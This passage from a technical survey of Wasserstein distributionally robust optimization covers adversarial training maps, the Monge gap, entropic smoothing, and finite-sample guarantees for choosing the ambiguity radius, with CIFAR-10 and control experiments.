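Below the threshold, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use a property that links the searches at different samples. Suppose that an adversary sends sample $x_1$ to $z_1$ and $x_2$ to $z_2$. Exchanging the two destinations leaves the distribution of moved points unchanged, and so also the expected loss. If the exchange lowers the total squared distance, the original plan was not optimal. The same argument applies to any reshuffling of $k$ destinations, so an optimal adversarial map $T$ must satisfy

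$$\sum_{i=1}^k \|x_i - T(x_i)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^k \|x_i - T(x_{\sigma(i)})\|_2^2$$

for every choice of samples and every permutation $\sigma$. A map with this property is cyclically monotone.

The Monge gap measures how far a map falls short of it:

$$M(T) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\|X - T(X)\|_2^2\big] - W_2^2(P, Q_T),$$

where $Q_T$ is the distribution of the moved points. It is the transport cost that the adversary could save while producing the same $Q_T$. Since each unit saved is worth $\lambda$, the map's objective falls short of the optimum by at least $\lambda M(T)$.

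On the real line, per-sample gradient ascent with small steps never violates cyclical monotonicity. If two moving points met, the loss would push both equally, but the penalty would pull each towards its own starting point, so the point that started on the left could not pass the other. In two dimensions, violations can occur because points can move around each other.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example of a loss with two long, narrow hills, one of height 200 centred at $(6,2)$ and one of height 500 centred at $(-6,-2)$. With $\lambda = 3$, ascent from $(-1,1)$ ends at $(2.17, 1.98)$ on the lower hill, and ascent from $(1,-1)$ ends at $(-3.96,-2.00)$ on the higher one, so the two points swap left-right order. We can calculate the following values from these destinations.

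| Destinations | Average squared distance | Average loss minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Found by per-sample ascent | 18.3 | 259 |
| The same two, exchanged | 14.0 | 272 |
| Both samples to the higher hill | 21.7 | 403 |

The exchange removes the Monge gap of 4.3 and gains 13, which is $\lambda$ times the gap. Sending both samples to the higher hill gains 145. The Monge gap gives a lower bound on the adversary's error, but here that bound is less than a tenth of the error. A map that leaves every sample in place also has a Monge gap of zero, even though it is useless as an attack.

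Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that if the loss is convex in $\theta$ with bounded gradients, the averaged model's excess robust risk after $H$ gradient steps is at most a term of order $1/\sqrt{H}$ plus the adversary's average error during training. A weak adversary can therefore leave excess risk that longer training doesn't remove.

### Two ways to repair the map

#### Sharing destinations across a batch

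Multi-start particle ascent runs some ascent steps on a batch of samples, then pools the points they reach. It assigns each sample $x_i$ the pooled point $z$ with the highest $\ell(\theta,z) - \lambda\|z-x_i\|_2^2$ and continues the ascent from there. The method repeats this for a few rounds and ends with a reassignment.

In the example with two hills, reassignment would move the sample stuck on the lower hill to the higher one. Reassignment can gain more than any exchange of destinations because several samples may be assigned to the same point. After the last reassignment, moving a sample to another's destination would bring no further gain, so the map is cyclically monotone on the batch.

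If every ascent runs until it converges, the destinations stop changing after finitely many rounds. For data with a positive density everywhere, the result also approaches the global optimum as the batch grows, whatever the value of $\lambda$. This helps little with images, because a batch of 256 points can't cover a space of 3,072 dimensions. The reassignment compares every sample with every pooled point, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

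#### Gradients of convex functions

The other repair trains one map for all samples and builds cyclical monotonicity into it. If $\psi$ is a differentiable convex function and $T = \nabla\psi$, then for any two samples

$$\psi(x_j) \ge \psi(x_i) + \langle T(x_i), x_j - x_i \rangle.$$

Setting $j = \sigma(i)$ and summing over all $i$ cancels the values of $\psi$ and leaves $\sum_i \langle T(x_i), x_{\sigma(i)} - x_i\rangle \le 0$. This is equivalent to cyclical monotonicity, as expanding the squares shows.

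Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues represent $\psi$ by an input-convex neural network, whose scalar output is convex in the input because the weights between its layers are positive and its activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. Automatic differentiation then gives the map $T$. In each training step, the adversary takes several ascent steps in the parameters of $\psi$, and the model takes one descent step in $\theta$. The map starts close to the identity, which stabilises training. Unlike multi-start ascent, the map assigns a destination to samples outside the batch. But convexity guarantees only that the map is monotone, and the trained map may still be far from the best one.

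### Results on images and in control

For the image tests, each method continued training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 30$. The attacks could move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Monge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | |
| Per-sample ascent with penalty | 90.1% | 48.9% | 0.0008 |
| Adversarial training with pointwise budget | 90.1% | 50.3% | 0.0008 |
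| Unconstrained network as map | 89.5% | 44.3% | 0.0033 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% | 0.0005 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 0.0000001 |

The gradient map gains almost nine percentage points over per-sample ascent. Some defences look robust only because their gradients mislead an attack. To check for this, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a simpler gradient attack. AutoAttack reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points more than the simpler attack for the gradient map, compared with 3.6 points more for per-sample ascent.

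None of these networks is among the most robust available, nor was that the paper's goal. The RobustBench networks discussed earlier average 75.78% at the same budget. Ordinary training also beat every robust method on two newly collected test sets for the same ten classes, with 87.1% on the first against 82.6% for the gradient map.

Wasted transport probably explains little of the gain on images. For per-sample ascent, $\lambda$ times the Monge gap is only about 0.024, which is small for a network that misclassifies half of the attacked images. Exchanging the destinations of two samples can reduce the transport cost only if the samples are closer together than the combined length of their moves. The earlier bounds imply that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 4 apart, so exchanges between them would require moves of about 2, each with a penalty of 120.

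A better explanation may be that the new methods find higher maxima. In the paper's regression experiment, the uncertainty is one-dimensional, so per-sample ascent is already monotone, yet multi-start ascent still did better. The paper attributes this to samples escaping weak local maxima.

The control task is to balance a pole on a moving cart when the pole's mass and length are uncertain. This uncertainty has only two dimensions, so samples lie close together and crossed paths are more plausible. The table gives the average number of steps before failure, out of a maximum of 1,000, with $\lambda = 1$. The last three environments lie outside the range used in training.

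| Environment | Ordinary | Per-sample ascent | Multi-start ascent | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 186 | 342 | 570 | 829 |
| Heavier pole | 179 | 279 | 426 | 725 |
| Shorter pole | 156 | 236 | 342 | 562 |
| Stronger gravity | 158 | 238 | 340 | 473 |

The gradient map also performed best at two lower values of $\lambda$. However, the ordinary controller already fails early in the original, unshifted environment, so part of the improvement may come from better training in general.

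Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test in 2017 with a simpler learning method and a maximum of 400 steps. Their ordinary controller lasted 399.7 steps in the original environment. With a heavier pole, it lasted only 150 steps, while the robustly trained controller lasted 334. This is cleaner evidence of robustness to a shift, although the robust controller also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more.

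### Exact convex programmes

For some losses no ascent is necessary. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, fixed labels and a $W_1$ ball, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus $\rho\|w\|_*$, as shown earlier. Minimising it is equivalent to

$$\min_{w,\,\lambda,\,s} \; \lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i \quad\text{with}\quad s_i \ge 0, \quad s_i \ge 1 - y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle, \quad \|w\|_* \le \lambda.$$

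This is a convex programme with one extra variable $s_i$ per sample. A standard solver finds the global optimum, so the certificate is exact at the chosen radius.

The same approach works for the maxima of concave functions described earlier, if each function is also convex in the decision. The loss of a deep network cannot be written as such a maximum with a manageable number of functions.

### Entropic smoothing and its bias

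A different approach replaces the search for one worst point by an average over many random ones. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, use the smoothed surrogate loss

$$\varepsilon \log \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\ell(\theta,\zeta) - \lambda c(x,\zeta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\right].$$

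The random points $\zeta$ come from a Gaussian around the sample, and the exponential gives most of the weight to points whose loss is high after subtracting the penalty. The smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the pointwise budget $\epsilon$) controls how concentrated the weights are. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the expression tends to the ordinary surrogate loss. For positive $\varepsilon$ it is differentiable, and a weighted average over sampled points estimates its gradient.

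The smoothed value is never above the exact one, because an average of exponentials can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose the loss is $z$, the sample is at 0, the ground cost is the squared distance, and $\lambda = \sigma = 1$. The exact surrogate loss is 0.25. The smoothed loss is 0.086 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.222 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.246 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

The bias also grows with the dimension. Adding 100 coordinates that don't affect the loss lowers the smoothed value at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to about $-2.4$, while the exact value remains 0.25. For fixed $\lambda$, this drop is the same for every model that ignores those coordinates, so it does not affect the choice between them. But the smoothed value is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case risk. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the bias but puts almost all the weight on a few sampled points, which makes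 the gradient estimates noisy.

Sinkhorn DRO, a method by Jie Wang, Rui Gao and Yao Xie, takes a smoothed problem of this kind as its objective. It adds an entropy term to the transport cost, so the adversary spreads each sample over many points instead of moving it to one. Because the smoothed problem is the objective, smoothing causes no error, but sampling still does. The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average, so an estimate from few points again understates the risk. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest that sampling bias is why Sinkhorn DRO deteriorated fastest among the robust methods in their regression experiment.

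On CIFAR-10, Sinkhorn DRO reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a related method that uses interacting particles reached 50.4%. Both were slightly more accurate than per-sample ascent despite having larger Monge gaps (0.0014 and 0.0056), which is further evidence that the Monge gap alone does not determine robustness.

### Expanding in a small radius

When the radius is small, a first-order approximation can replace the search. For a large $\lambda$, the best move from $x$ is approximately $\nabla_z\ell/(2\lambda)$, and the surrogate loss is approximately

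$$\ell(\theta,x) + \frac{\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,x)\|_2^2}{4\lambda}.$$

Above the concavity threshold, penalised training therefore acts much like adding a penalty on the squared gradient. Substituting this approximation into the dual formula with budget $r^2$ and minimising over $\lambda$ gives an increase in risk of $r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_z\ell\|_2^2}$, which is the first-order rate given earlier for a $W_2$ ball.

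In their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues derive the attack on image classifiers described earlier from an expansion for general $W_p$ balls with $p > 1$. They also use it to estimate accuracy under attack without running one. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified images, $W$ the average loss on misclassified ones, and $V(r)$ the worst-case risk at radius $r$. If a small attack mainly moves images from the first group to the second, the accuracy $A_r$ under attack satisfies, to first order,

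$$A_r \;\ge\; \frac{W - V(r)}{W - C}.$$

For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy, $C = 0.2$ and $W = 2.2$ has an average loss of 0.4. If the expansion predicts a rise to 0.6, the estimated accuracy is $(2.2 - 0.6)/2$, or 80%.

Computing these estimates for a batch of 100 images with a ResNet-18 took about half a second, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. For the largest networks, the estimates took 1.5 seconds and AutoAttack took 2,369. The estimates were reliable for small budgets, but at the standard pointwise budget of 8/255, the supposed lower bound was above the measured accuracy for some networks, so it is not a certificate. The 2023 paper proposes training methods based on the expansion but does not test them.

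### Cost and guarantee

The table lists seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) on four GPUs, from the CIFAR-10 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. Adversarial training with a pointwise budget took 659 seconds per epoch.

| Method | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Convex programme | One call to a solver | Exact worst-case risk, for simple losses |
| Per-sample ascent, $\lambda > L/2$ | 5 to 10 times ordinary training on MNIST | Certificate, exact at the radius reached |
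| Per-sample ascent, smaller $\lambda$ | 1,320 s | None in general |
| Multi-start ascent | 3,612 s | Monotone on the batch |
| Gradient of a convex network | 4,037 s | Monotone everywhere |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 6,241 s | Converges to a smoothed problem under suitable conditions |
| First-order expansion | About one gradient per image | Accurate only as the radius tends to zero |

The gradient map takes about three times as long as per-sample ascent, despite the claim in the paper's text that it is faster than every other DRO baseline. Monotonicity is also a much weaker guarantee than a certificate, because it rules out one kind of mistake by the adversary but gives no upper bound on the worst-case risk.

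### Constraints and data streams

Many decisions outside classification have constraints that are awkward to handle in a gradient step. Villuendas and colleagues combine the smoothed surrogate loss with the Frank-Wolfe method, which only requires minimising linear functions over the feasible set. In traffic assignment, where the decision is how much traffic each road carries, each minimisation is a shortest-path problem. In a spanning-tree problem with uncertain interaction costs between edges, it is an ordinary minimum spanning tree problem. Each step moves the current decision part of the way towards the minimiser, so it stays in the feasible set.

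In the experiments, decisions from ordinary training had higher costs on new data than predicted, whereas the robust decisions had lower costs than predicted. The sampling can require a lot of computation. For a graph with 50 vertices and 350 edges, 100 training scenarios and ten random points per scenario, one full gradient requires about 122 million random numbers. Each step therefore uses a small subset of the scenarios.

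When data arrive one observation at a time, solving the whole problem again after each one is wasteful. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, update the decision with a single subgradient step per observation. At each step, a separate routine finds a nearly worst-case distribution in the Wasserstein ball centred on the empirical distribution of the data so far, and the decision maker adjusts to that distribution. The method outputs the average of all decisions up to that point.

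For losses that are a maximum of finitely many convex-concave functions, and for data without heavy tails, they prove that this average converges to the best robust decision for the true distribution at a fixed radius. With $m$-dimensional data and a $W_p$ ball, the excess risk after $T$ observations is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)^{\min\{1/m,\;1/(2p)\}},$$

except in the borderline case $p = m/2$, which the theorem leaves out. In a simulated inventory problem with one uncertain quantity, the excess fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to 0.0000055 after 10,000, only slightly more than when solving the full problem each time. The number of points at the centre of the ball can grow with every observation, however, so the search for the worst case can become more expensive even though the decision itself needs only one step.

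## What finite samples guarantee and how the radius is chosen

The training methods described so far take the radius as given or replace it with a fixed multiplier. To choose a radius, a modeller must decide what the ball should contain. Let $P$ be the distribution that produced the training data, $P_n$ the empirical distribution of the $n$ samples, and $Q$ the distribution on which the model will run. The ball is centred at $P_n$, so its radius must cover both the sampling error between $P_n$ and $P$ and any later shift from $P$ to $Q$.

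### Two allowances in one radius

The triangle inequality for the Wasserstein distance gives

$$W_p(P_n, Q) \le W_p(P_n, P) + W_p(P, Q).$$

If the sampling error is at most $a$ and the shift is at most $s$, a $W_p$ ball of radius $a + s$ around the sample contains $Q$. More data reduces $a$ but not $s$.

The radius is the sum of the distances allowed for the two purposes, not of the transport costs. In $W_2$, allowing 0.1 for each purpose requires a radius of 0.2. The budget on the average squared distance is then 0.04, twice the 0.02 obtained by adding the two separate budgets of 0.01.

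### Covering the true distribution

Suppose for now that the distribution doesn't shift later. If the ball contains $P$, every model's worst-case risk is at least its true risk, because $P$ is one of the distributions the opponent may choose. This holds for all models at once, including the one training selects, however large the class of models is. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn based the first finite-sample guarantee for Wasserstein DRO on this argument.

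The ball may need a large radius to contain $P$. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) shows that for data in $d$ dimensions with $d > 2p$ and light enough tails, $W_p(P_n,P)$ is at most of order $n^{-1/d}$. For the uniform distribution on a cube, the order can't be smaller. If we divide the unit cube into $n$ cells of equal volume, each cell contains one sample on average, but about 37% contain none. The mass in an empty cell has to come from samples outside it, and much of that mass travels a distance comparable to the cell's side length, $n^{-1/d}$.

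With a million samples, the side length $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.25 in 10 dimensions and 0.87 in 100 dimensions. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or about a thousand times as many for $d = 10$ and $10^{30}$ times for $d = 100$. Raising the confidence level has little effect on the radius by comparison. For bounded data and $r \le 1$, the probability that $W_p(P_n,P)$ exceeds $r$ is at most $C e^{-c n r^d}$ for constants $C$ and $c$. If $C = 1$ and $d = 10$, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the radius by only 9%.

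*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the convergence rate depends on the dimension of the data, not of the space containing them. If images with thousands of pixels vary in only 20 independent ways, the rate is about $n^{-1/20}$, which is still 0.5 for a million images. When a distribution has a density in $d$ dimensions, approximating it with any distribution on $n$ points leaves an error at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, so choosing the points more cleverly than by random sampling doesn't improve the rate.

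Even without the curse of dimensionality, a higher order $p$ requires a larger radius. Let $P$ have half its mass at 0 and half at 1. In a sample of a million, the share at 0 is typically off by about 0.0004, and that much mass has to move a distance of 1. $W_1$ is then about 0.0004 and $W_2$ about 0.02, while $W_\infty$ is 1 unless the sample splits exactly in half. A pointwise budget, which bounds $W_\infty$, is therefore a poor way to allow for sampling error.

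### Covering only the losses

Kuhn and colleagues point out that the guarantee can hold even when the ball does not contain $P$. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula, a small $W_1(P_n,P)$ means the sample averages of all 1-Lipschitz functions are close to their true averages. The guarantee concerns only the losses of the models under consideration, usually a much smaller set of functions.

Linear losses show how much this helps. Let the loss be $\langle w, z\rangle$ for a weight vector $w$, with Euclidean distance as ground cost. The worst-case risk over a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ is the sample average of the loss plus $r\|w\|_2$. This upper-bounds the true risk for every $w$ exactly when $r$ is at least the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. If each of the $d$ features has variance 1, this distance is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The table compares the two radii for a million samples,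 ignoring constants.

| Dimension | Radius that contains $P$ | Radius that covers every linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

At the smaller radius, $P$ is almost certainly outside the ball, but the worst-case risk of every linear model is still an upper bound on its risk under $P$.

#### Profile inference

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, require only that the ball contain some distribution for which $\theta^*$, the best parameters under the true distribution, are optimal. The profile function at $\theta$ is the lowest transport cost from $P_n$ to a distribution for which $\theta$ is optimal. Its value at $\theta^*$ varies from sample to sample, and the 95% quantile of that value is the smallest transport budget that meets the requirement for 95% of samples.

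For example, suppose the loss is $(\theta - z)^2$ for a single number $z$. The best parameter is the true mean, and it is optimal for any distribution with that mean. The closest such distribution to the sample in $W_2$ is the sample with every point shifted by the same amount, so the distance is the absolute error of the sample mean. The radius is then about $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $z$, or 0.02 for $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$.

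For the square-root lasso, where the radius is the weight of the penalty, the method prescribes

$$r = \frac{\pi}{\pi - 2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1 - \alpha/(2d)\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

at confidence level $1 - \alpha$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is 0.096 for 100 features and only 0.126 for 10,000 features. In experiments, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation and avoided fitting the model at many different radii. Its general theory is asymptotic, however, so it promises nothing for a particular sample size. It also concerns the best parameters and does not say that the worst-case risk of each model exceeds its true risk.

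#### Bounds for a fixed sample size

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, fills both gaps for general losses. For one fixed loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell] + L\sqrt{\tau t/n}.$$

The constant $\tau$ depends on how light the tails of $P$ are, and $\tau = 2D^2$ is enough for data in a set of diameter $D$. If the loss maintains its maximum slope $L$ far from the data, the worst-case risk over a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ is exactly $\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell] + rL$, so a radius of $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ covers the sampling error. For $D = 1$, a million samples and 95% confidence, this radius is about 0.0024 in any dimension.

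To cover a whole class of models with $k$ parameters, Gao applies this to a fine grid of parameter values. The radius grows to order $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to logarithms, and models between grid points add a remainder of order $1/n$. For a neural network with ten million parameters and a million samples, $\sqrt{k/n} \approx 3.2$. A radius that large is useless for data in a set of diameter 1. In some cases, a finer measure of complexity removes the dependence on $k$.

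#### Bounds without a remainder

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves an upper bound on the true risk with no remainder term, for a $W_2$ radius of order $1/\sqrt n$. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the result to general transport costs and to losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks.

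Le and Malick's proof turns the sampling error into a reduction of the budget. They show that, with high probability, every model and every multiplier $\lambda$ above some positive $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda] - \mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell_\lambda] \le \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

for a constant $\alpha$. Adding $\lambda\rho$ and rearranging gives

$$\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell_\lambda] \;\ge\; \lambda\Big(\rho - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Big) + \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda].$$

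Minimising both sides over $\lambda$ shows that the worst-case risk around the sample at budget $\rho$ is at least the worst-case risk around $P$ at budget $\rho - \alpha/\sqrt n$. The remaining budget, $\rho - \alpha/\sqrt n$, covers a later shift.

The argument requires the optimal multiplier to be bounded away from zero. The multiplier reaches zero once the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest, which happens at 0.45 in the four-point example. The smallest such budget over all models in the class is the critical radius, and above it the bound for at least one model equals that model's maximum loss. If the class contains a model whose loss is the same everywhere, the critical radius is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

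Le and Malick's $\rho$ bounds the transport cost, so when the cost is squared distance, a $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ corresponds to a $W_2$ radius of order $n^{-1/4}$. Azizian and colleagues get a smaller radius by assuming that the average squared gradient of the loss is bounded away from zero across the class. Without this assumption, $n^{-1/4}$ can be necessary. Suppose the true distribution puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and a smooth loss rises from 0 to 1 between these points and is flat at both. The average loss on the sample typically differs from the true average by about $1/\sqrt n$. Small moves gain almost nothing where the loss is flat, so the opponent has to move mass a long way. Within a $W_2$ radius of $r$, it can move only about $r^2$ of the mass that far, so $r$ must be of order $n^{-1/4}$ to cover the sampling error.

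The table gives $W_p$ radii, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Radius | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | $n^{-1/d}$ | Worst-case risk is at least the true risk, for any class of models | Light tails |
| Blanchet and colleagues | $n^{-1/2}$ | The best parameters are optimal for some distribution in the ball | Large $n$, loss convex in the parameters |
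| Gao | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | True risk is at most the worst-case risk plus order $1/n$ | Light tails, Lipschitz loss or gradient |
| Azizian and colleagues | $n^{-1/2}$ in $W_2$ | Worst-case risk is at least the true risk | Compact convex space, twice differentiable losses, non-zero average gradients |
| Le and Malick | $n^{-1/2}$ in $W_1$, $n^{-1/4}$ in $W_2$ | Worst-case risk is at least the true risk | Compact space, compact class of continuous losses |

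The constants omitted from the rates can be large. Le and Malick's $\alpha$ depends on the largest loss, the complexity of the class and $1/\lambda_{\text{low}}$. If all three equal 1, then $\alpha$ is about 293 at 95% confidence, so a million samples require a budget of 0.29. The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which in this case is about 2.6 million divided by the square of the critical radius. For deep networks, the complexity term grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and the theorem proves that $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ exists but doesn't give its value. Le and Malick leave an efficient way to choose the radius to future research.

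If sampling error requires a $W_2$ radius of $r_n$ and the modeller uses a larger radius $r$, the rest can cover a shift. Azizian and colleagues give a bound that covers every $Q$ with $W_2(P,Q)^2 \le r(r - r_n)$, which allows a slightly larger shift than the triangle inequality does. For $r = 0.05$ and $r_n = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.045 instead of 0.04.

### How close the robust learner comes to the best model

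An upper bound on a model's risk doesn't show that a better model was out of reach. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, compare the model that minimises worst-case risk around the sample with the model that minimises it around $P$. Let the data space have diameter $D$, and let every loss be $L$-Lipschitz with values between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the worst-case risk of the learned model around $P$ exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

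$$\frac{48\,\mathfrak{C}}{\sqrt n} + \frac{48\,L D^p}{\sqrt n\; r^{p-1}} + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $r$ is the $W_p$ radius and $\mathfrak{C}$ measures the complexity of the class.

For $p = 1$, the radius drops out and the bound has the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. For $p = 2$, a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ makes the second term constant, so more data doesn't reduce it. The result therefore suits a fixed radius that allows for a shift. Even for $p = 1$, the second term remains when the radius is zero, although a bound for ordinary training doesn't need it. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* gives a bound that reduces to the ordinary one at radius zero.

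Lee and Raginsky also give an example in which robust training finds the better model and ordinary training never does. The data are uniform on $[0,1]$, and there are two models. One has a loss of 1 everywhere, while the other has a loss of 0 at points below 1 and a large loss, say 100, from 1 onwards. Ordinary training always selects the second model, which fails badly if the data shift slightly to the right. With a $W_1$ radius of 0.001, robust training rejects that model if any sample lies above 0.9, because moving a mass of just over 0.01 from there to 1 raises the average loss above 1. The probability that no sample lies above 0.9 is 35% with 10 samples and 0.5% with 50.

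### Setting the radius from unlabelled target data

When target inputs are available, a modeller can measure part of the shift. Lee and Raginsky compute $W_p$ between the source and target inputs, add an allowance for the sampling error of each set, and use the total as the radius for robust training on labelled source data.

The radius $r$ can be chosen from the inputs alone if they determine how far apart the labelled distributions are. Lee and Raginsky assume that the optimal transport map between the two input distributions is invertible and preserves labels, so that each input has the same label probabilities before and after the move. A drifting sensor might satisfy this assumption. When it holds, the labelled distributions are exactly as far apart as the input distributions, and the ball of radius $r$ around $P$ contains $Q$.

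Any two distributions in this $W_p$ ball are at most $2r$ apart, so the expected loss of an $L$-Lipschitz model differs between them by at most $2Lr$. Write $R_Q$ for the risk on the target, $\bar R$ for the worst-case risk over the ball, $\hat\theta$ for the learned model and $\theta^*$ for the best model on the target. Then

$$R_Q(\hat\theta) \le \bar R(\hat\theta) \le \bar R(\theta^*) + \text{excess} \le R_Q(\theta^*) + 2Lr + \text{excess},$$

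where the excess is the bound from the previous section. Unlike the domain-adaptation bounds described earlier, this one contains no joint error, because the assumption about labels takes its place.

That assumption can fail without any sign in the inputs. In the earlier example, where class A moves from 0 to 4 and class B from 1 to 3, the optimal map for squared distance sends each class to the other's new position. The measured $W_2$ distance between the inputs is 3. If changing a label costs at least 1, the labelled distributions are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ apart, so a radius of 3 would exclude the target distribution.

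The sampling allowances bring back the curse of dimensionality. With 10-dimensional inputs and a million samples from each domain, they add up to about 0.5, ignoring constants. For $L = 1$ and losses between 0 and 1, the term $2Lr$ is then at least 1 even if the two domains are identical, so the bound is vacuous. The published formula for the allowance uses $n^{-p/d}$, which is the wrong exponent when $p > 1$. Fournier and Guillin's theorem bounds $W_p^p$ and therefore gives $n^{-1/d}$ for $W_p$. For $p = 2$, $d = 10$ and a million samples, the published formula gives 0.06 instead of 0.25.

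### Central limit theorems for adversarial risk

A confidence interval would be more informative than an upper bound with large constants. Kim and Kwon take a step towards one for the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach. Let $R^*(P)$ be this risk when the adversary subtracts a transport cost from the classifier's loss. Their first theorem states that

$$\sqrt n\,\Big(R^*(P_n) - \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(P_n)\big]\Big) \to \mathcal{N}\big(0, \operatorname{Var}_P[g(X,Y)]\big),$$

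where $g$ consists of the optimal dual potentials, one for each class.

The theorem describes how much the computed risk varies around its average across samples, not around $R^*(P)$. That average is too low, because a classifier can exploit gaps between sample points that the population would fill. Kim and Kwon's bound on the excess risk of a classifier learned from the sample is of order $n^{-1/d}$ for $d \ge 3$, so the bias may be far larger than the random variation, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$.

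Their second theorem removes the bias by adding smooth random noise to the inputs in both the sample and the population. The difference between the two risks, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, then has a normal limit centred at zero. If the limit's standard deviation is 0.4, for instance, 10,000 samples give a 95% interval of $\pm 0.008$. This interval is for the risk on noisy inputs, which may differ from the risk on clean ones.

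#### Why the pointwise budget is excluded

Both theorems require a transport cost that grows smoothly, such as $(d(x,x')/\epsilon)^q$ with $q > 1$. They don't cover the usual pointwise budget, where moves are free up to $\epsilon$ and impossible beyond it. Kim and Kwon explain why with three equally likely classes at the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, measuring distance by the sum of absolute coordinate differences. For $\epsilon = 1$, the adversary can move all three classes to the origin, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, the adversary can no longer move it to the same place as either of the others, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. Because the risk can jump like this, it need not converge as the sample approaches the population.

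The potentials also have to be unique, or the variance is not well defined. In ordinary transport, the free additive constant in the potentials does not affect the variance, because the two samples have fixed sizes. Here it does, because the number of samples in each class is random. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, provided the optimal plan leaves some mass unmatched. For more than two classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

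### Cross-validation and the size of a future shift

As Gao notes, modellers often choose the radius in practice by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train at several candidate radii on all parts but one, and measure the ordinary loss on the remaining part. They repeat this, holding out each part in turn, and choose the radius with the lowest average loss.

This procedure adapts to the model and avoids the large constants of the theorems, but it only addresses sampling error. The held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so the held-out error can reflect the harm from protecting against a shift but not the benefit. Suppose two hospitals have identical training data, but one will later install a scanner that raises every measurement by 1. Any rule that uses only the training data selects the same radius for both, although only one needs to allow for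 a shift of 1. Radii of order $1/\sqrt n$ have the same limitation, because they tend to zero as data accumulate and eventually become smaller than any fixed shift.

Data from several periods contain some information about shifts. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), which deals with uncertain electricity prices, suggests backtesting as an alternative to cross-validation for choosing the radius. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones tests the model on changes that actually happened. The chosen radius is then appropriate if future changes are about as large as past ones. The paper's experiments only compare four radii between 0.25 and 2.

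Two papers from August 2026 connect the radius with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a threshold that a new error will exceed with at most a chosen probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* proposes using the conformal correction to guide the scale of the radius, but warns that the correction controls only one quantile and does not guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, one model predicts the centre of the ball, a second predicts the radius, and a conformal step calibrates the result. Calibration was reliable in controlled experiments, but the learned radii were not consistently smaller and the decisions were not consistently better.

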